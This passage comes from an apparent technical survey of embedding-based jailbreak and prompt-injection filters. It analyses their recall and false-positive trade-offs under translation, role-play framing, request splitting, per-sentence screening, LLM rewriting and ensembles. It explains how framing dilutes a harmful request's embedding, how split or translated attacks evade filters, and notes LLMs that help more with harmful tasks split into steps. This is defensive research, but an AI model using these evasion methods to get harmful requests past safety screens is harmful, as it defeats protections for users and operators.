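The lower figure is therefore impossible if these results are correct. The table with the higher figure also agrees with the other detailed results. According to that table, translation lowered the AUC on Safe-Guard only from 0.993 to between 0.977 and 0.991.

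All the foreign-language prompts, including the harmless ones, were machine translations from English. An attack written in Russian might follow local patterns that no English template shares, and ordinary Russian prompts might score differently from prompts translated from English. The three languages are also among the best documented, so the results provide little evidence about less documented languages such as Tamil or Burmese.

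### The threshold behind the 96% reduction

Alanova and colleagues also sent the attacks to three LLMs, with and without the filter. On prompt-injection-safety, the filter reduced successful attacks by 96.2% on average. It could not have achieved this reduction at a 1% false positive rate, where it caught only 20 to 26% of attacks.

In the Russian test on Qwen3-4B, only 8 of 500 attacks passed the filter, which was typical. Based on the published success rates, 4 to 14 attacks passed in each translated set with at least one successful attack, so the filter caught 97 to 99% of the attacks in those sets.

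Even the all-language threshold of 0.66 seems too strict to explain this result. The codebook-size test on the same dataset appears to have used this threshold, and the full codebook caught 70 to 91% of translated attacks while blocking 29 to 55% of harmless prompts. Either the success-rate test used a still lower threshold, or some of the 500 attacks were translations of prompts in the codebook, which would raise their scores.

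The same method gives the recall on the other datasets, and matching it with the published threshold results gives a likely FPR:

| Dataset | Average reduction in successful attacks | Recall on translations | Likely FPR on translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection-safety | 96.2% | 97–99% | tens of per cent |
| Safe-Guard | 50.0% | 69–77% | 0.1–0.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 43.7% | 48–70% | 32–46% |
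| Aegis | 18.6% | 20–27% | 7–10% |

The four reductions are not comparable because the filter flagged a much larger share of harmless prompts in some tests than in others. Only the Safe-Guard result comes from a setting that most operators could accept.

On Safe-Guard, the filter caught about seven in ten translated attacks but prevented only half of the successes, because the attacks it missed were more likely to succeed than those it caught. Of the 500 attacks that M2M100 translated into Russian, 142 reached Qwen3-4B, and 44 of those (31%) succeeded. Of the 358 blocked attacks, 50 (14%) had succeeded without the filter. In 17 of the 18 translated tests on this dataset, the attacks that passed had a higher success rate than the full set.

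Some of these numbers may be copying errors, because GPT-3.5's results on M2M100's Arabic translations are identical to Llama's on three of the datasets.

### What a larger codebook adds

A larger codebook raised both recall and the FPR on translated prompts, as it had on English ones. On M2M100's Russian version of prompt-injection-safety, using the whole codebook instead of a quarter of it raised recall from 64.5% to 81.6% and the FPR from 23.2% to 43.9%. On Aegis in English, recall rose from 16.9% to 28.8% and the FPR from 5.5% to 11.8%.

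Alanova and colleagues did not reset the threshold for each codebook size, so a larger codebook may only have made the filter block more of everything. Their results at other thresholds allow a rough check. For Google's Chinese translations of prompt-injection-safety, a quarter of the codebook caught 74.4% of attacks at an FPR of 32.0%. The full codebook caught 72.3% at an FPR of 29.4% and 78.5% at 36.4%. Interpolating linearly between those two points gives 74.6% at 32.0%, practically the same as the quarter-size codebook. Lowering the threshold could therefore have had much the same effect as enlarging the codebook.

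The results on Safe-Guard are more favourable to larger codebooks, because of an oddity in the data. On M2M100's Russian translations, recall rose from 61.1% with a quarter of the codebook to 74.5% with three quarters, then fell to 70.9% with all of it. Recall cannot fall this way at a constant threshold, because extra entries never lower a score. The 70.9% result matches one that Alanova and colleagues list elsewhere for a threshold of 0.70, so they probably raised the threshold for the full codebook. Even so, the full codebook caught more attacks than a quarter of it and had a lower FPR, 0.12% instead of 0.30%. More entries therefore seem to help when new attacks follow the same templates as the stored ones.

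### Translating before screening

An operator can translate each prompt into English and screen it with an English filter. Based on Alanova and colleagues' results, even a perfect translation would only raise their codebook's recall to the English level, a gain of 4 to 13 points on Safe-Guard and none on Aegis.

The broadest evidence on translation comes from content moderation. *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors of toxic comments in 17 languages. Translating comments into English first gave a higher AUC than a classifier that had not trained on the dataset in question in 13 of the 16 languages where that comparison was possible. It also gave a higher AUC than a classifier trained on similar data in three of the seven languages where one was available.

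Bell and colleagues found that the benefit of translation over multilingual classifiers grew with the amount of text available in a language and with the quality of the translation. In low-resource languages, those with little available text, translation had a clear advantage over an LLM that judged the comments itself. Alanova and colleagues cite this study as evidence that translation helps especially in low-resource languages, but the comparison with multilingual classifiers showed the opposite.

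Four of the 13 wins also show only which method did less badly, because both did worse than guessing (an AUC below 0.5) in those languages. This happened in six languages in total: Hebrew, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu. Five of the six datasets came from one collection, whose labels may reflect a different definition of toxicity from the one the classifiers learned.

Translation can also remove the detail that a filter needs. When Michail and colleagues translated both sides of their German–French test into English, LaBSE's success rate fell from 94.4% to 91.8%. In most of the new failures, the translator had replaced a specific term with a broader English one, which made the true translation harder to tell from the near-misses. The smaller E5 model, which had scored lowest without translation, improved from 87.1% to 90.8%. Translating first may therefore help an embedder with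 poor cross-lingual alignment but slightly harm one with good alignment.

The translator can also fail. Bell and colleagues found that an LLM with safety training sometimes refused to translate toxic text, and that further training on translation reduced these refusals in every language. A filter could treat a refusal itself as a warning sign. An LLM translator might also follow an injected instruction instead of translating it, so a model built only for translation is probably safer.

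*Sentra-Guard* (2025) describes a security filter that translates input before detection. It reports detection rates above 96% in English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi, but elsewhere gives the rate for Arabic and Hindi as above 94%. It also reports near-perfect results on a large public benchmark, which are hard to trust without a test on unfamiliar attacks.

### Storing attacks in several languages

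An operator can translate the known attacks once instead of translating every prompt. The best available evidence comes from a trained detector rather than a codebook. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (*One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, 2026) trained a small language model to recognise jailbreaks and tested it in English and ten other languages, including Bengali, Tamil, Burmese and Swahili.

| Training data | Recall | Approximate FPR |
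|---|---|---|
| English only | 10.6% | 0.3% |
| With plain machine translations | 98.5% | 5.2% |
| With filtered translations | 97.3% | 0.3% |

The false-positive rates are calculated from the published precision and the 330 harmless test prompts. When trained only on English data, the detector caught 35 of 330 jailbreaks (10.6%). If it caught all 30 of the English ones, it caught only 5 of the 300 in other languages. Part of this failure came from the training method, since the same model caught 47.3% after ordinary training on English data.

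Jiang and colleagues filtered the translations by translating each one back into English and discarding it if the meaning had changed. They also dropped jailbreaks that no longer worked on an LLM and harmless prompts that no longer produced a similar answer. This filtering removed nearly all the false positives but slightly reduced recall.

The detector also caught most jailbreaks in languages missing from its training data. When Jiang and colleagues withheld one language at a time, recall in that language was between 93% and 100%, except in Burmese, where it was 83%. Each language had 30 jailbreaks, so a single miss lowers recall by more than three points. The test prompts were translations of the same 60 English originals, and the headline results come from the best of five training runs, so the true performance is probably a little lower.

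By contrast, Tan and colleagues found that adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil comments to Singlish training data lowered the F1 on one Tamil test from 50.9% to 23.1%. They suspect that the LLM lost the comments' toxicity in translation or misunderstood their context. The results may differ because jailbreak templates are probably easier to translate than slang and insults, and because Jiang and colleagues tested on machine translations, which resemble machine-translated training data. An operator should therefore check translated attacks with native speakers or by translating them back.

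Translating Alanova and colleagues' codebook into three languages would quadruple it to 55,244 entries. If the embedder gives higher similarity scores to texts in the same language, harmless Russian prompts would also score higher against Russian attacks than they did against English ones. The operator would then have to reset the threshold and could lose some of the gain in recall.

### A threshold for each language

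When a translated attack scores lower only because of its language, a separate threshold for that language can catch it. The operator sets this threshold in the usual way, but uses only harmless prompts in that language. On prompt-injection-safety, the threshold for an FPR of about 1% was 0.79 in English and between 0.73 and 0.75 for the translations. With the English threshold, the filter would require a higher score than necessary to flag an attack in Russian, Chinese or Arabic.

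Safe-Guard shows how much recall depends on the threshold. At a common threshold of 0.70, the filter caught 69 to 77% of translated attacks and blocked at most 0.3% of harmless prompts. With thresholds of 0.66 to 0.67, set separately for each translation, it caught 79 to 88% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The operator could catch these additional attacks by recalibrating the thresholds, without new attacks or a new embedder.

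A similar correction helps search engines. *The Cross-Lingual Cost* (2025) describes a search over Arabic and English documents that takes the ten best results in each language instead of the twenty best overall. Accuracy improved by about 3 to 5% with BGE-M3 and by about 20% with multilingual E5, the embedder with the stronger language preference.

The filter has to identify a prompt's language before it can choose a threshold, and the language of short or mixed prompts is difficult to identify. It could score each sentence against the threshold for that sentence's language, but every extra score is another chance of a false positive. The operator also needs enough harmless prompts in each language to set its threshold reliably. With only 100, the one or two highest scores determine the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate.

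For languages with too little traffic to calibrate, the operator can send prompts to an LLM instead. When Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-5 to label their test prompts safe or unsafe, it caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks across the eleven languages. It also flagged about 9% of the harmless prompts, a rate that may be tolerable for a small share of traffic but would be far too high for a whole service.

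## Role-play, fiction and professional pretexts

An attacker can also leave a request in plain English and surround it with a story, a role for the model to play or a professional reason for asking. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt as a combination of a goal and a framing, and defines a class of attacks that change the framing but keep the goal. A capable LLM can pick the goal out of the story and act on it, but a sentence-embedding model has to fit both into one vector.

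### How a frame dilutes a request

Suppose that the pooled vector of a prompt is a weighted average of two vectors of length 1, r for the request and f for the frame around it:

e = w r + (1 − w) f

Here w is the request's share of the weight. If r and f are at right angles, the similarity between the prompt and a stored copy of the bare request is

cos(e, r) = w / √(w² + (1 − w)²)

With equal weights, the similarity is 0.71. If the request supplies only a fifth of the weight, the similarity falls to 0.2/√(0.04 + 0.64), or about 0.24. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 would catch the request only if it supplied about half the weight or more.

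Real sentences are seldom at right angles. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, embedded the sentences of two text collections and measured the average distance between them, which differed greatly between embedders. If c is the cosine between the request and the frame, the formula becomes

cos(e, r) = (w + (1 − w)c) / √(w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)c)

The table applies it to a request with a fifth of the weight, assuming the request and the frame are as similar as two average sentences.

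| Embedder | Average similarity of two sentences | Framed request and bare request | Rescaled so that average sentences score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| bge-large | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| e5-large | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.34 |

The raw scores look much better than 0.24, but harmless sentences score higher too. After rescaling, little of the improvement remains.

How much the frame's sentences vary also matters. Gao and colleagues prove that if a text's vector is the plain average of k sentence vectors, the average similarity between the text and its sentences is √(1 − C(k − 1)/k), where C is the average distance between two of the sentences. The text therefore resembles its sentences less when they are more varied. The researchers tested this on bge-large with ten-sentence texts, encoding each text whole instead of averaging sentence vectors, and found a rank correlation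 of 0.88 between the variety of the sentences and their distance from the text.

However, a high average similarity between the sentences and the whole text can hide a low similarity for one sentence. If the embeddings of a request and four frame sentences are all at right angles to one another, each has a similarity of 0.45 with the whole text. If the four frame sentences instead point in the same direction, the average rises to 0.82, but the request's similarity falls to 0.24 while each frame sentence's rises to 0.97. A coherent story can therefore hide a request better than unrelated sentences can, and an evaluator who pads test attacks with random text may underestimate the problem. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a different type of detector, whose recall withstood random harmless padding but not deliberately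 chosen words.

### Where real encoders differ from the formula

The weighted average is a fairly good approximation, but it isn't exact, because an encoder mixes the tokens before it pools them. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (Lee, Goel and Ramchandran, 2024) fitted each document's vector as a weighted sum of its sentences' vectors. Across eight embedders and five datasets, the best-fitting sums explained 88% of the variation on average.

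The weights tended to be larger for early sentences, even in shuffled texts. Position alone explained less than 2% of the variation in the weights, so there were many exceptions, but it can still clearly affect the vector. For BGE-M3 and an E5 model, adding meaningless filler amounting to a fifth of the text lowered the similarity with the original to 0.963 when the filler was at the end and 0.885 when it was at the start. In the right-angle formula, 0.885 corresponds to a weight of about a third for the filler.

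*An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) found the same tendency in a commercial embedder. On one dataset, text-embedding-3-large's vector for a whole text had a similarity of 0.87 with its beginning, 0.75 with its middle and 0.73 with its end. Embedders that keep only the start-of-text marker's vector also favour early passages, and according to *LMK > CLS* (2026), training on short texts strengthens this bias. A role or pretext usually comes before the request, so the request will often have less weight in the embedding than its length suggests.

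Other departures from the formula can make an attack easier for the filter to detect. A thriller about a poisoner shares some subject matter with a request about poisons, so the fictional frame may bring the prompt closer to stored attacks. Many harmless thrillers would also be closer to those attacks for the same reason.

### When the frame is familiar

Dilution has the opposite effect once the codebook contains a framed attack. Suppose it stores a jailbreak in which a role-play template supplies four fifths of the weight, and a new prompt puts a different request into the same template. If the requests and the template are all at right angles to one another, the two prompts' similarity is 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. The filter will therefore catch almost every reuse of the template, including harmless requests such as one for a birthday poem.

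Reused templates probably contributed to the high recall that Galinkin and Sablotny measured on JailbreakHub, a collection of human-written jailbreaks. Some of the harmless prompts their detectors blocked in that test may have been role-play, but the researchers do not report how many.

Storing harmless role-play as well may not solve the problem. The vLLM Semantic Router flags a message when its similarity to known jailbreaks exceeds its similarity to harmless examples by at least 0.10. Suppose an operator stores a jailbreak and a harmless prompt that share the template, and the router compares each message with the nearest example of each kind. An exact copy of the jailbreak then scores 1.00 against the stored jailbreak and 0.94 against the harmless prompt. The difference of 0.06 is below the threshold, so the router would let the copy through.

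Rule-based scoring has a related problem with professional pretexts. The scoring system in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* adds 1.2 points for phrases such as "act as" and 3.6 for an attempt to set aside the rules. A prompt that announces an unrestricted persona scores 4.8, while a request for the steps of a phishing attack, framed as role-play by a security researcher, scores 0.9. The phishing request is less conspicuous than the well-known persona template because it reads much like what security researchers really write.

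Measuring how strongly a filter reacts to frames requires harmful and harmless requests in the same frames. Farzam and colleagues built such a collection, with 6,269 prompts. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing harmful and harmless prompts, changing either the goal or the frame while keeping the other, and they added each goal without any frame. If a filter blocks a harmless goal only when it appears in a suspicious frame, the frame caused the false positive.

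The same kind of data can train a better classifier. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, put both harmful and harmless training prompts into jailbreak templates, so that the template could not predict the label. Their classifier takes a language model's internal activations as input, but an operator could train one on sentence embeddings in the same way. SecWest's conference talk *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal* describes a classifier that predicts a prompt's harmfulness, goal and framing separately. Its developers retrain it on the attacks it misses and the legitimate prompts it wrongly blocks.

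### Three attack families in Reflex-Guard

Ahmed and colleagues tested their filter, Reflex-Guard, on three families of disguised attack separately, so their results allow a comparison between a harmless-looking structure and other disguises. The filter embeds each prompt with bge-small-en-v1.5, a small English model, and passes the vector to a classifier. They trained seven kinds of classifier on 26,000 prompts, half of them harmful, from Anthropic's red-teaming dataset, and half harmless, from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions. The best classifier, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, caught 95.9% of harmful prompts in the main test with a precision of 95.2%. A vote among the five nearest training prompts, the design most like a codebook, caught 86.0%.

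The main test was probably easier than described. The harmful test prompts reportedly came from three collections absent from training and made up 56% of the 4,568 test prompts, but the published accuracy, precision and recall of the seven classifiers are consistent only with a harmful share of about 51%. With a 56% share, for instance, the nearest-neighbour vote would have an accuracy of 90.3%, not the published 91.2%. The whole pool of 30,568 prompts is 51% harmful, so the results may come from a random split of that pool, with every source in both the training and the test data. In addition, all the harmless prompts came from one source, and the classifier could have learned to recognise its style.

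For the three attack families, Ahmed and colleagues used the best classifier and its default threshold of 0.25, then a threshold of 0.03:

| Attack family | Prompts | Mean score | Caught at 0.25 | Caught at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request followed by a noisy suffix | 60 | 0.79 | 100% | 100% |
| Request in Base64, decoded before embedding | 100 | 0.63 | 100% | 100% |
| Request split across a harmless-looking structure | 60 | 0.05 | 0% | 100% |

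A noisy suffix leaves the request in plain words and adds text with little meaning, so the vector still mostly reflects the request. The structured prompts break the request into parts and spread them through a scenario such as research or teaching. The filter caught none of the 60 attempts at the default threshold, so its true recall on this family is unlikely to exceed 5% at that setting.

### Whether a lower threshold repairs the miss

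Ahmed and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.03 catches all 60 structured prompts and blocks none of 2,000 harmless ones, but their other figures conflict with both claims.

They report that the structured prompts mostly score between 0.019 and 0.023, so a threshold of 0.03 would miss most of them. However, they also report a mean score of 0.05 and recall of 100% at a threshold of 0.03, 75% at 0.04, 58% at 0.05, 33% at 0.06 and zero at 0.07. Those recall figures imply a mean between 0.047 and 0.057, which is consistent with the reported mean. The narrow range is therefore probably wrong, and the recall at 0.03 may be correct.

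The reported figures for harmless prompts conflict more seriously. Ahmed and colleagues report that no harmless test prompt scored above 0.027. If so, precision at the default threshold of 0.25 would be 100%. The published precision is 95.2%, which implies that the filter blocks about 5% of harmless prompts if the test was evenly balanced, and 6% if its composition was as described. For logistic regression, Ahmed and colleagues also report a false positive rate of 5.4% at this threshold. Lowering the threshold cannot reduce false positives, so the rate at 0.03 would be at least 5% and could be much higher.

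The right fix depends on whether the highest harmless score, 0.027, or the precision is wrong. If 0.027 is correct, the filter misses the structured prompts because its threshold is poorly calibrated, and lowering it would catch them with almost no additional false positives. If the precision is correct, about one harmless prompt in twenty scores higher than any of the structured attacks. A 1% FPR would then require a threshold above 0.25, where the filter catches none of them. The precision seems more trustworthy because it is consistent with the accuracy and recall published beside it and with the stated FPR for logistic regression.

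Ahmed and colleagues also suggest applying the lower threshold only to prompts that mention research, education or an assigned role. This would leave most traffic unaffected, but the extra false positives would fall on researchers, teachers and people who use the service for role-play. An operator who wants such a rule should use harmless prompts from those groups to set the lower threshold.

The same embedder, bge-small, did worse in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*. Logistic regression on its embeddings caught 51% of attacks from the training sources at a 1% false-positive rate, but only 19% of harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark it had not trained on. The classifier had just 694 training prompts, which may explain part of the gap between these results and Reflex-Guard's.

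### Screening by permitted topic

A filter can also admit only prompts that resemble permitted ones. It then needs no examples of attacks, and an unfamiliar attack doesn't get through merely because it differs from known ones. *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation* (Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, 2026) tested this design for a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export controls.

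The researchers averaged the embeddings of 86 permitted questions and refused any query whose similarity to this average, the centroid, was below a threshold. They chose the threshold that most accurately classified those 86 questions and 86 off-topic ones. For comparison, they trained a support vector machine (SVM) on the same 172 questions. An SVM separates two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples of each.

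They then put one to five random terms from an export-control glossary in front of off-topic queries, to see whether the added words would get the queries admitted. With 336 queries from a Japanese safety dataset, the two screens refused the following shares:

| Embedder | SVM, 1 term | SVM, 5 terms | Centroid, 1 term | Centroid, 5 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-bert-base-ja | 89% | 57% | 78% | 20% |
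| bert-base-japanese | 96% | 64% | 71% | 58% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 98% | 68% | 55% | 9% |
| bge-m3 | 97% | 70% | 71% | 29% |
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 98% | 51% | 99% | 100% |

With four of the five embedders, the SVM refused more of these queries than the centroid did at every number of added terms. Rzepka and colleagues' conclusion that the centroid is more robust holds only for the last embedder.

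The centroid's result with bge-multilingual-gemma2 is also hard to interpret. Its refusal rate rose slightly as the queries gained more export-control vocabulary. Rzepka and colleagues suggest that the permitted questions cluster so tightly that any added words push a query away from them. If so, added words might also push away a legitimate question, for instance when a user explains the background first. The study does not report how many legitimate questions each screen refused, and a screen that refused everything would also score 100%. The study used all 86 permitted questions to compute the centroid, which left none for a separate test.

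The cross-lingual test has the same gap. Rzepka and colleagues translated 34 off-topic queries into English and gave them to the screens built from Japanese questions. The centroid refused all 34 with three of the embedders, 28 with bge-m3 and 27 with sentence-bert-base-ja. The SVM refused 33 or 34 with every embedder. Even a perfect result on 34 queries is compatible with a miss rate of 8%. One of the embedders with a perfect score, bert-base-japanese, was trained only on Japanese and may have placed all English text far from the Japanese questions. If so, the screen would also have refused an English speaker's question about export controls.

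A topic screen suits a service with one narrow subject. It can stop people from using the chatbot as a free general-purpose LLM, which was the main concern of Rzepka and colleagues, and it may refuse encoded or strange text without special handling. A general assistant has no such subject. If its screen compares prompts with the centroid of questions about cooking, tax and programming, a threshold loose enough to admit all three would also admit many attacks. Comparing prompts with individual permitted examples avoids this averaging, but the examples have to cover everything users may legitimately ask. Short follow-ups such as "And the second one?" have no topic to screen.

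The screen also cannot stop an attack that falls within the permitted subject, such as a request for help with evading export controls. A harmful request on another subject can also get through if it is framed as part of the permitted one. In the right-angle example, a prompt with a fifth of its weight on a harmful request and the rest on the permitted topic has a similarity of 0.97 with the topic and 0.24 with the harmful request alone, so it would pass both an allow list and a deny list.

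### Screening each sentence separately

If averaging hides a request, the filter can embed each sentence separately and use the highest score:

s(x) = max over sentences xⱼ of s(xⱼ)

A harmful sentence inside a long story then scores as high as it would alone. But false positives add up, as they do when a filter scores several decoded versions of a prompt. If each harmless sentence exceeds the threshold with probability p, and the sentences are independent, a harmless prompt of n sentences is blocked with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 20 sentences and p = 1%, this probability is 18%. To keep it at 1%, the operator would need a threshold that only one harmless sentence in 2,000 exceeds. Sentences from the same prompt resemble each other, so the real increase should be smaller.

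Short segments also lose context. "How do I kill it?" is harmless in a message about a frozen computer program but may be alarming on its own. *PromptLocate* (2025), a method for finding the injected part of a text, splits a sentence wherever the similarity between neighbouring words drops, because single words give too little context and a whole sentence can contain both clean and injected text.

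*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) restores some of the missing context for injections hidden in documents by comparing each sentence of the document with the user's instruction and with the document's other sentences. It uses a model that classifies whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. "Forward this thread to Anna" would stand out if the user had asked only for a summary. The comparison requires a trusted instruction, so it offers little help with a jailbreak, where the user's own message is the attack.

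An intermediate option is to screen the first sentence of a prompt, then the first two, and so on. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) trained a language-model classifier on such partial prompts. It caught 97% of the malicious ones and flagged about 8% of the harmless ones. An embedder could score the same partial prompts, but each additional sentence of story would dilute a request that came earlier. Overlapping windows of two or three sentences would limit the dilution and keep some context.

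None of these methods works if every segment is harmless by itself. The structured prompts that Reflex-Guard missed split one request into several such segments. An attacker can also spread the segments over several messages. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) found that LLMs gave more help with a harmful task when it arrived as a series of harmless-looking ones. To recognise such an attack, the filter has to work out what the segments mean together, and neither the average of their vectors nor the highest single score represents that.

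### Removing the frame before scoring

An operator can have an LLM restate the prompt instead of cutting it into pieces. *SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) instructs an LLM to write five versions of each prompt that are more direct and omit unneeded settings, roles and justifications. Four LLMs then rate the original and the five versions for risk from 0 to 10. The filter blocks the prompt if the average rating of any version reaches 6. In less clear cases it passes on either the riskiest version or the original, with a warning to the target model.

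Wang and colleagues tested the system against three jailbreak methods. On average, it stopped 91.4% of attacks on a version of Llama 3 without safety training and 100% of those on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek's own refusals account for much of the second result, since they stopped between 48% and 85% of attacks without the filter, depending on the method. The two models refused 8% and 12% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, about two percentage points more than without the filter.

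These results are encouraging, but each prompt requires 24 ratings as well as the rewriting, so the system loses the speed that makes embedding filters attractive. A variant that needs less computation would embed the rewritten versions and compare them with a codebook of bare requests. If the rewriting worked, the request would again account for most of the vector. This variant is untested, and the rewriting model could refuse the prompt or follow an instruction inside it.

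Rewriting can also remove context that matters. A nurse who asks what dose of a drug is lethal may need the answer to keep patients safe, but without the mention of nursing the question looks much more suspicious. Wang and colleagues tell the rewriting model to keep any context that is a real part of the request. However, the model has only the prompt to judge from, so it cannot always distinguish a false pretext from a true one.

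## When several embedding models can miss less than one

Decoding, translation and rewriting all change the prompt before an embedder scores it. An operator can instead score the unchanged prompt with several embedders, hoping that at least one places it near a stored attack. The benefit of such an ensemble depends on how the operator combines the results and how often the embedders miss the same attacks.

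### Five ways to combine embedders

The simplest rule is to block a prompt if any embedder flags it. Reliability engineers call the two-member version a 1-out-of-2 system. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the example of a plant's protection system in which either of two channels can trigger a shutdown. Under this rule, an attack gets through only if every embedder misses it, but each extra embedder can also block harmless prompts that the others would admit.

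A majority vote blocks a prompt only if more than half of the embedders flag it. This prevents one embedder's mistake from blocking a harmless prompt, but it also lets an attack through when only one embedder flags it.

Both rules reduce each score to yes or no. Averaging the scores and applying a single threshold keeps more information, since two scores just below their thresholds may together be good evidence of an attack.

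An operator can also join the vectors end to end and train one classifier on the result. A 384-number vector and a 1,024-number vector make one of 1,408 numbers, and the classifier learns a weight for each number. Comparing joined vectors with a codebook adds much less than training a classifier, because if each embedder's part has length 1, the cosine between two joined vectors is the average of the two separate cosines.

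A learned combiner uses only the embedders' scores and learns from labelled prompts how much weight to give each one. With two embedders and logistic regression, it learns only three numbers, compared with 1,409 for the joined vectors, so it needs far fewer examples. Either kind of classifier can learn to recognise the source of its training prompts, as Fomin's did, and perform better in testing than in use.

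### Putting scores on a common scale

An average of raw cosine scores from different embedding models means little, because unrelated texts score far higher on some models than on others. Subtracting each model's average score for unrelated texts corrects this offset but leaves differences in spread. If scores for harmless texts vary over a range of 0.5 on one model and 0.1 on another, the combined average mostly follows the model with the wider range.

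Ranking each score against harmless traffic removes both differences. The operator runs K harmless prompts through each embedder and stores their scores. A new prompt with score s then has the rank

u = (1 + number of stored scores ≥ s) / (K + 1)

If 49 of 9,999 harmless prompts score at least as high as the new one, u is 0.005. Blocking every prompt with u ≤ 0.01 gives an FPR of about 1% with any embedder, as long as the stored prompts resemble the service's traffic. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses the same formula to test whether two neural networks represent data more similarly than expected by chance.

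The method needs many harmless prompts. With only 99 (K = 99), the lowest possible rank is 0.01, so a word-for-word copy of a stored attack gets the same rank as a prompt that barely outscores all the harmless ones.

Ranks also make it possible to compare combination rules at the same FPR. Suppose that attack A has a rank of 0.001 on one embedder and 0.5 on the other, while attack B has a rank of 0.03 on both. If harmless prompts' ranks on the two embedders were independent, the thresholds for a 1% FPR and the results would be:

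| Combined score | Threshold | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower of the two ranks (block if either flags) | 0.005 | 0.001, caught | 0.03, missed |
| Average of the ranks | 0.071 | 0.25, missed | 0.03, caught |
| Product of the ranks | 0.0013 | 0.0005, caught | 0.0009, caught |

Attack A falls in one embedder's blind spot, so a plain average of the ranks cancels out the other embedder's strong warning. Multiplying the ranks, which amounts to averaging their logarithms, keeps that warning and also catches the attack that both embedders score as mildly suspicious. In practice, a harmless prompt's two ranks are unlikely to be independent, so the operator has to set the threshold using the combined scores of real harmless prompts.

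### How often two embedders miss the same attack

Suppose that two embedders each miss a share p of attacks. Let M₁ be 1 if one embedder misses an attack and 0 if it catches it, and define M₂ in the same way for the other. The product M₁M₂ is 1 only for a joint miss, so the joint miss rate is the average E[M₁M₂]. The correlation between the misses is

r = (E[M₁M₂] − p²) / (p(1 − p))

and rearranging gives

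joint miss rate = p² + r·p(1 − p)

If two embedders each miss 30% of attacks (p = 0.30) and their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), they jointly miss 9%, so blocking whatever either one flags raises recall from 70% to 91%. Each additional 0.1 of correlation adds 2.1 percentage points to the joint miss rate. At r = 0.6, the joint miss rate is 21.6% and recall is 78.4%, and at r = 1 the second embedder does not improve recall.

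If the miss rates differ, the formula becomes

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The combined miss rate can never exceed the smaller of the two models' miss rates, but it equals that rate when the weaker model misses everything the stronger one misses. In Alanova and colleagues' tests on M2M100's Chinese translations of prompt-injection-safety, BGE-M3 caught 21.6% of attacks and E5 caught 4.8%. Together they would catch between 21.6% and 26.4%, depending on how many of E5's catches BGE-M3 missed. An evaluator should therefore compare an ensemble with its best member, because a comparison with the average member would include a gain that the operator could get by switching to BGE-M3 alone.

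For three or more embedders, the correlations between pairs do not determine how many attacks all of them miss. The evaluator has to count those attacks directly.

### The shared false-positive budget

Two screens that each block 1% of harmless prompts together block between 1%, if they always block the same ones, and 2%, if they never do. Comparing the pair with a single screen at 1% can make the second embedder look useful when much of the gain comes from blocking more prompts overall. The comparison is fair if both thresholds are set so that the pair blocks 1% in total, or if the single screen is allowed to block as many harmless prompts as the pair.

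For example, suppose that each of two embedders alone catches 63% of attacks at an FPR of 0.5%, 70% at 1% and 76% at 2%. These figures are invented. If the operator sets each to 0.5% and the correlation between misses is 0.6, the joint miss rate is

0.37² + 0.6 × 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.277

The pair catches 72.3% of attacks, compared with 70% for one embedder at 1%, so the apparent gain of 8.4 points shrinks to 2.3. If the correlation were above about 0.70, the pair would do worse than one embedder with the whole budget.

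The calculation assumes that the two embedders wrongly flag different prompts. If they wrongly flag exactly the same ones, both can stay at 1% and the pair keeps the full gain. A block-if-any rule therefore works best with embedders that miss different attacks but wrongly flag the same harmless prompts. Both may wrongly flag harmless questions that quote an attack, for example.

A majority vote, by contrast, allows each screen a higher false-positive rate than the combined system. If false positives were independent, three screens could each flag 5.9% of harmless prompts, and a two-out-of-three vote would still block only 1%. The operator could then lower all three thresholds considerably and catch many harmful prompts that the screens had missed. Shared false positives reduce this allowance, because a harmless prompt that all three screens flag is blocked under any voting rule.

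### Measures of diversity

To measure how much two embedders' misses overlap, an evaluator runs both on the same attacks, each at the threshold it would have in the ensemble, and counts four outcomes. These invented counts for 1,000 attacks match the example with p = 0.30 and r = 0.6:

| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 616 | 84 |
| A misses | 84 | 216 |

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, studied ten ways to express such overlap. Several use only these four counts. If N₁₁ is the number both catch, N₀₀ the number both miss, and N₁₀ and N₀₁ the numbers that only A or only B catches, then

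double-fault rate = N₀₀ / N = 21.6%
disagreement = (N₁₀ + N₀₁) / N = 16.8%
Q = (N₁₁N₀₀ − N₁₀N₀₁) / (N₁₁N₀₀ + N₁₀N₀₁) = 0.90

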